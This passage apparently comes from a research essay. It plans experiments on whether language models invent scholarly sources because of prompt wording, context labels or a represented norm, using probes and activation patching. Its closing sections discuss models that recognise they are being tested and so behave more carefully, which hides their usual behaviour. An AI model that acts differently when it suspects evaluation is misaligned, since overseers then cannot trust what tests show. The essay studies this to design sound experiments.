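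The written clauses evidently had some influence of their own. But GLM-4.5-air broke the two remaining clauses almost half the time, and Gemma broke them more often than it followed them. If fine-tuning had taught the models to do whatever the charter requires, they should have followed these two clauses too. The results look more like five separate habits, plus a weaker tendency to do what the documents described, than a single commitment to the charter.

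## Tests that could tell the explanations apart

No published experiment appears to have asked models for both articles and stories, varied the wording separately, and counted the invented sources. In a simple version of the experiment, every prompt asks for a passage that mentions earlier scholarship on street lighting and birdsong. Researchers would cross two contexts with two kinds of wording:

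- Scholarly: "My short story is finished. Compose a paragraph for my journal article that reviews previous scholarship on artificial light and dawn song."
- Narrative: "My short story is finished. Now my journal article. It isn't even four and the robin under the street lamp is singing. Go on from there, and bring in the people who studied such birds before."

Swapping "short story" and "journal article" gives the two story prompts. Half of the prompts should name the finished text last, so that word order can't act as a cue.

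The test should include some topics on which the model can name real works when asked directly. If it invents a source in an article on one of these topics, a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the invention. The prompts shouldn't require a fixed number of references, so that the model can leave gaps. The person checking the references shouldn't know which prompt produced them.

### Reading the four rates

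The table shows made-up results for two imaginary models. Each number is the percentage of passages with at least one invented reference.

| | Model A, scholarly wording | Model A, narrative wording | Model B, scholarly wording | Model B, narrative wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article | 5 | 40 | 5 | 10 |
| Story | 10 | 60 | 55 | 60 |

The effect of wording is the average rate with narrative wording minus the average rate with scholarly wording. The effect of context is the average rate for stories minus the average rate for articles.

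- Model A, wording: (40 + 60)/2 − (5 + 10)/2 = 50 − 7.5 = 42.5 points
- Model A, context: (10 + 60)/2 − (5 + 40)/2 = 35 − 22.5 = 12.5 points
- Model B, wording: (10 + 60)/2 − (5 + 55)/2 = 35 − 30 = 5 points
- Model B, context: (55 + 60)/2 − (5 + 10)/2 = 57.5 − 7.5 = 50 points

Model A's results would count against both the label and the norm explanations, because narrative wording raises its rate of invention from 5% to 40% even when it is told plainly that the passage is for an article. Model B's results would count against the wording explanation, because its behaviour depends mostly on which text the passage is for.

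The averages can mislead, though, because the norm forbids inventing sources in articles but permits it in stories without requiring it. A writer who is free to invent sources might do so more often in a lively scene than in a dry lecture. Suppose a third model invents sources in 5% of articles with either wording, in 10% of scholarly stories and in 60% of narrative ones. Its wording effect is 25 points, nearly as large as its context effect of 30, even though wording makes no difference in articles. The rates for articles are therefore the better test of whether wording overrides the norm.

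With 200 passages for each of the four combinations, the standard error of each effect for Models A and B would be about 2.8 points. But that calculation treats the wordings as fixed, and another narrative wording might give a different result.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, shows how much a probe's results can depend on the wording of the prompts. The study concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that a prompt is a test. Noël wrote six ways to present a task as a test and six ways to present it as ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs around identical task text. Each pair gave a direction in the activations, which Noël scored by how well it separated test prompts from ordinary ones. Across four small Qwen models, the correlation between this score and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on the pair. A researcher who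 tried only one pair could have concluded that larger models are more aware of tests or that they are less aware, depending on the pair chosen.

More tasks would not have helped, because directions from the same pair of wordings but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had a similarity of only 0.37. For comparing models, Noël estimates that about nine pairs would be enough under favourable assumptions. That number doesn't apply directly to articles and stories, but for the same number of passages, it would be better to use twenty wordings with ten topics each than one wording with two hundred topics.

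### Why Model B might have only labels

Model B's results fit the norm explanation, but they could also come from a model that only labels the context and has learned to cite real works in articles and invent them in stories. Testing more articles and stories can't separate these explanations, because the requirement to cite real works always changes with the kind of text. The tests below vary the two separately.

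**A paper inside a novel.** The surrounding text can change what a research paper requires:

| Passage | Who is really asserting it | Must its sources exist? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A paper by the ornithologist, printed in chapter 12 of the user's novel | Nobody | No |
| An afterword about the research behind the novel, signed by the user | The user | Yes |
| An afterword signed by the ornithologist | Nobody | No |
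| The user's own article about the novel | The user | Yes, but it may discuss Hollis as a source that exists in the novel |

If Model B used only the label of the innermost text, it would cite real works in the ornithologist's paper, as it does in other papers. If it used only the label "novel", it would invent sources in the user's afterword too. Either result would count against the norm explanation. A model that gets all four right could still be using finer labels, since its training text includes novels with mock papers and afterwords. The researchers should therefore add combinations the model has probably never seen, such as the list of sources in a bus company's report that a character reads aloud in a radio play. Habits alone would not clearly determine the model's response there, but a model that represents why the ornithologist may invent sources could apply the same reason.

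**An announced change of convention.** The prompt says that a journal's editors have voted to allow invented sources in the April issue. More invention after this announcement would be weak evidence by itself, because the phrase "invented sources" might prompt the model to invent some. So researchers should also score behaviours that the announcement doesn't mention:

- Asked to review another contributor's manuscript for the issue, does the model stop objecting to a made-up source?
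- Does it stop warning the user to check the references?
- Does it still describe birds accurately?
- Does it still avoid attributing invented findings to living researchers?

If the norm explanation is right, the model should stop objecting and warning but remain as accurate about birds and living researchers as before, because the editors changed only one rule. If the announcement merely gave the issue a label such as "joke", the model would probably become careless about the birds too. The prompt shouldn't include examples of articles with invented sources, because the model could imitate them without using the announcement.

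The opposite change is just as useful. A library could announce a short story competition in which every cited work must exist. A model that represents this requirement should stop inventing sources in its stories but still invent people and events. A model that only reacts to the mention of invented sources would still invent them.

**Comparing an enforced rule with a common habit.** Suppose the prompt contains twenty articles from an imaginary newsletter whose editor publishes every submission and adds a note to each. Sixteen articles open with an anecdote. Only eight name the library where the author read each source, and the editor complains about the omission in the notes on the other twelve. In twelve of the twenty notes, the editor mentions whether the article opens with an anecdote, but doesn't complain either way, so both features come up equally often in the notes.

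The model must then write the next article in 150 words. If it copies what is usual, it will open with an anecdote about 80% of the time and name the library about 40% of the time. If it has learned what the editor requires, it will name the library nearly every time and drop the anecdote when space is short. Like the limit in Wynn and colleagues' experiment, the 150-word limit keeps the model from including both to be safe.

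**Misjudged contexts.** A user who writes, "I need the dawn song passage for chapter three by tonight," could be working on a thesis or a novel. If a model's style depends on a single judgement about context, mistaking the thesis for a novel should change how it cites, how it hedges and whether it invents sources, all at once. If each behaviour has its own cues, the three should go wrong more independently.

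Suppose each behaviour suits a story in 40% of many such requests. If the three were independent, all of them would suit a story in 6.4% of requests (0.4³). If a single judgement about the context controlled all three, that figure could reach 40%. Researchers should measure each behaviour in a separate answer, because a model that has invented a source may write the rest of the passage to match. They should also compare requests written in a similar style, since a chatty tone could affect all three behaviours.

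A joint shift would be evidence for a shared context state, which both the label and the norm explanations include. To separate those two, researchers could look for cases where the model gets the rule wrong. For example, in a long conversation, the editors might allow invented sources and later forbid them, and the model might miss the second decision. It would still represent that it is writing an article, so if the norm explanation is right, it should keep the scholarly citations and hedges, and its only error should be inventing sources.

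| Test | If only wording matters | If the model has context labels | If the model represents the norm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ornithologist's paper in a novel, scholarly wording | Few invented sources, as in other scholarly passages | Few if the label is "article", many if it is "novel" | As many invented sources as in other stories with scholarly wording |
| Editors allow or reject invented sources | Same rate of invention when the words are the same | Same rate of invention | More invention when editors allow it, and no objection to other people's invented sources |
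| Library competition for stories | As many invented sources as in similar requests | As many invented sources as in other stories | Real sources, but invented people and events |
| Newsletter with an enforced rule | Copies the phrases that occur most often | Anecdote in about 80% of articles, library in about 40% | Library nearly always, anecdote if there is room |
| Ambiguous "chapter three" | Citing, hedging and invention follow their own cues | All three shift together | All three shift together, but a mistake about the rule changes only invention |

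### Is an announcement just another cue?

A sceptic could say that the April test begs the question:

1. The editors' vote reaches the model only as words in the prompt.
2. On the wording explanation, the model reacts to words.
3. So any reaction to the vote supports the wording explanation.

This argument treats everything in the prompt as a cue, but the wording explanation has to name particular ones. Researchers can keep those the same and change what they mean. For example, the same words can report opposite decisions:

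- "The editors adopted the proposal to allow invented sources and rejected the proposal to print in colour."
- "The editors adopted the proposal to print in colour and rejected the proposal to allow invented sources."

Researchers can also make the cue arbitrary. Half of the prompts define a "category K" issue as one that allows invented sources and a "category J" issue as one that forbids them, and the other half swap the definitions. Later the user says only that her article is for a category K issue. The letter K has no connection with invention in the training text. If the model invents sources only when the prompt defines category K as allowing them, a habit attached to the letter can't explain the difference.

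The sceptic might reply that the model attends to the phrase "allows invented sources" in the definition and responds to that. This could be how the model retrieves the information, but it doesn't explain why the model would also stop objecting to somebody else's made-up source. To explain that, the sceptic has to posit a state that different announcements produce and that affects several behaviours governed by the same rule. Such a state would be very hard to distinguish from a norm representation.

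It also matters who states the norm, because a journal's editors can change its rules and the user's flatmate can't, even if he announces the change in the same words. There is some evidence that models weigh a stated norm differently depending on the rest of the prompt. Arif and colleagues looked at true norms that went against a model's default advice. For countries outside the English-speaking group, the models followed such norms 61% to 67% of the time when the prompt didn't name the country, and 88% to 92% when it did. But naming the country also made Llama and Gemma more likely to follow false norms, which suggests that they treated the country's name as a sign of credibility and didn't check the norm against what they knew.

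As with Kripke's rival rules, though, the tests can exclude only the cues that somebody has thought to vary.

### Probes on wordings they haven't seen

If a model passes these tests, researchers can look for the internal state that explains its success. A probe for the norm "sources must be real" has to work on wordings that weren't in the probe's training data and beat a classifier that only counts words.

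*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) shows what can happen without such checks. Devbunova varied a prompt's purpose (test or ordinary use) independently of its format (benchmark or casual) and trained probes on activations from Llama-3.1-8B. The standard probe was trained only on benchmark questions and casual everyday requests. Another was trained on all four combinations, so it could not rely on format alone. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as a test.

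| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four combinations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Everyday requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Everyday requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |

When Devbunova rewrote everyday requests in an academic tone without the benchmark layout, the standard probe classified almost none of them as tests. The probe was therefore responding to the layout, not to formal language.

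*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) seems to me to overstate its result when it describes the other probe as recovering a genuine signal of context. The opening line of a dialogue contains little to indicate that it comes from a benchmark. Crossing the training data removes one shortcut but can leave others. The probe was trained on lines from the same collection, so it may have learned to recognise the collection.

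More closely matched prompts leave fewer shortcuts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built its direction from 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic, which differed only in the words suggesting a test or ordinary use. For the citation norm, even those words can match. Researchers could combine the swapped requests for an article and a story with the swapped decisions about invented sources and colour printing, letting the same editors handle both texts. This gives four prompts with exactly the same words:

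| | Editors allow invented sources | Editors reject invented sources |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Article | Invention permitted | Invention forbidden |
| Story | Invention permitted | Invention forbidden |

A classifier that counts words can't do better than chance on these prompts (AUROC 0.5). In Noël's study, word counts alone separated the standard test from ordinary prompts with an AUROC of 0.993.

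Researchers would train one probe to identify the kind of text and another to identify the requirement, then test both on new phrasings and on theses, afterwords and reports. If only the first probe worked on these, that would favour the label explanation. If both worked, the model would have information that a context label doesn't supply. Even then, the second probe could be detecting the editors' decision without the model applying it, so the next step is to change the model's internal state.

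### Patching a story into an article

The same four prompts are suitable for activation patching. The run that receives the patch is an article for which the editors have rejected invented sources. Every answer starts with the same fixed words, such as "Earlier work by", so the next token should be a surname. The steps are as follows:

1. Choose a topic on which the model knows a real author. Let M be the score of that author's surname minus the score of a plausible invented one.
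2. Run a story prompt in which invention is permitted, and save the whole residual stream at the last token before the surname, at one layer.
3. Run the article prompt and put the saved activation in the same place.
4. Calculate how far the patch moved M from its value in the article towards its value in the story:

f = (M_article − M_patched) / (M_article − M_story)

If M is 3 in the article, −1 in the story and 1 after the patch (invented numbers again), then f is (3 − 1)/(3 + 1), or 0.5, which means the patch has moved M halfway from its article value to its story value. Researchers should repeat this at every layer and with many surnames, and also patch from the article into the story.

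A successful patch from that story doesn't show whether a label or a norm was responsible, because both differ between the runs. Patches from the other prompts can help:

| Saved activation comes from | If only wording matters | If the model has context labels | If the model represents the norm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Story, invention permitted | No change | More invention | More invention |
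| Story, invention forbidden | No change | More invention | No change |
| Article, invention permitted | No change | No change | More invention |
| Another article, invention forbidden | No change | No change | No change |

The article that permits invention is the most informative source for the patch, because it matches the run that receives the patch in both kind of text and wording. But the patch could still carry information about the editors' decision rather than the requirement that follows from it. If it carries the requirement, the same activation should also work when patched into a thesis, and it should make the model less likely to object when it reviews someone else's invented source.

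The researchers should also let the model write whole passages, since a change in one surname's score may not change the final text. They would have to repeat the patch at each new token, because later tokens can attend to the original prompt and recover the editors' real decision. The passage should stay in scholarly prose. If it shifts to dialogue and descriptions of weather, the patch has transferred the style of fiction as well as permission to invent.

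### When a patch works for the wrong reason

Swapping the whole activation moves a lot of unrelated information, so researchers usually go on to look for a single direction that has the same effect. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that such a direction can work by switching on a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Their toy network copies a number x to its output through three hidden units:

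h = (x, 0, x) and output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The unit h₁ varies with x but has no effect on the output. The unit h₂ could affect the output but is always 0, so the output normally depends only on h₃. Suppose we patch from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. The network now behaves as if its input were 5, although h₃ is still 1, because the patch used the difference in h₁ to change h₂.

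Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, in sentences where the model must identify which of two people received something. The table shows how much different patches reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What the patch replaces | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
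| The direction found by optimisation | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, the direction seemed to carry the relevant information, but replacing the whole activation, which includes that direction, didn't help at all. In the residual stream, all three patches worked. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching in the residual stream, because all information at a given position passes through it. They also recommend checking any direction with further experiments.

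In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the test for an illusion also rejects good explanations. In the toy network, h₃ is plainly the unit that matters. But if researchers remove the part of its direction that has no effect on the output, as the test requires, patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5. Wu and colleagues also point out that the MLP direction changed GPT-2's actual answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. They prefer to measure how often a patch produces the exact answer the proposed explanation predicts.

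This makes the test a weaker definition of an illusion, but the warning still applies. For the citation experiment, I would trust a "permission" direction only if patching the whole residual stream at the same place also worked, and if the direction changed the references in finished passages as well as the scores.

Patches can also produce activations that would never occur in a normal run. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that this is common across many methods. These activations can be harmless, but they can also trigger hidden pathways while the output still matches the researchers' prediction. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tests methods for detecting such cases on real models with added pathways that have no effect on the ordinary test prompts, so the right verdict is known. It also cites a finding that patching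 estimates include more unwanted interactions when the two runs' activations are further apart, which is another reason to keep the article and story prompts nearly identical.

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library, offers a practical check. It measures how far a patched activation a lies from the average μ of normal ones, allowing for how they usually vary:

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

Σ is the covariance matrix of the normal activations. By default the library flags any activation whose distance D is above 2. But D grows with the number of dimensions, and for a vector of 4,096 normally distributed numbers a typical value is about √4096, or 64. Unless D is rescaled, a threshold of 2 would flag nearly every activation. It would be safer to flag patched activations whose D is larger than that of, say, 99% of activations from ordinary article and story runs.

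### Directions that change their meaning

A direction that represents "permitted" at the start of a conversation may represent something else later. Gemma's factuality direction, for example, reversed for some questions during role-play. The citation experiments should therefore begin with single requests. Before interpreting a probe later in a conversation, such as in chapter twelve of a novel, researchers should test it at that point on passages whose requirements are already clear.

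These tests also shouldn't rely on a small pilot model. Lampinen and colleagues saw similar reversals in the 12- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma models, but little reliable change in the 4-billion-parameter one. Finding directions without labels doesn't solve the problem either, because an unsupervised method the team tried often scored below chance after a long conversation, even on general science questions unrelated to the conversation's topic.

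### Models that recognise a test

A request for a journal article that begins with a robin under a street lamp is unusual, and so is a journal that votes for invented sources, so a model might infer that someone is testing it and become more careful. Devbunova cites a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues in which the best models distinguished transcripts of tests from those of ordinary use with an AUROC of about 0.83, compared with about 0.92 for people.

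Recognising prompts as tests could make Model A look like Model B. Suppose that Model A would normally invent sources in 40% of articles with narrative wording, but recognises three quarters of the prompts as tests and invents no sources in response to those. Its measured rate is then 0.25 × 40%, or 10%, the same as Model B's. The problem is worst for unusual combinations of context and wording, which best separate the explanations.

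Telling a model about a test can also change more than one thing. After the chakras conversation, a further exchange partly restored Gemma's factuality margin. The user first said that the model had been "undergoing evaluation", and the scripted reply then criticised the earlier answers. Lampinen and colleagues' result therefore doesn't show how much of the recovery came from the mention of evaluation. The same exchange reduced the margin on general science questions.

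Researchers could take the unusual requests from real users where possible, and place the others among ordinary tasks such as correcting a draft. They could ask a separate copy of the model how likely each prompt is to be a test, and compare passages only when their prompts have similar ratings. They could add an explicit notice of testing to half the prompts in every group. If the notice hardly changes how often the model invents sources, recognising a test probably can't explain the results. A probe for evaluation awareness would be a poor substitute for these checks, because a low score might mean only that the prompt doesn't look like a benchmark question.
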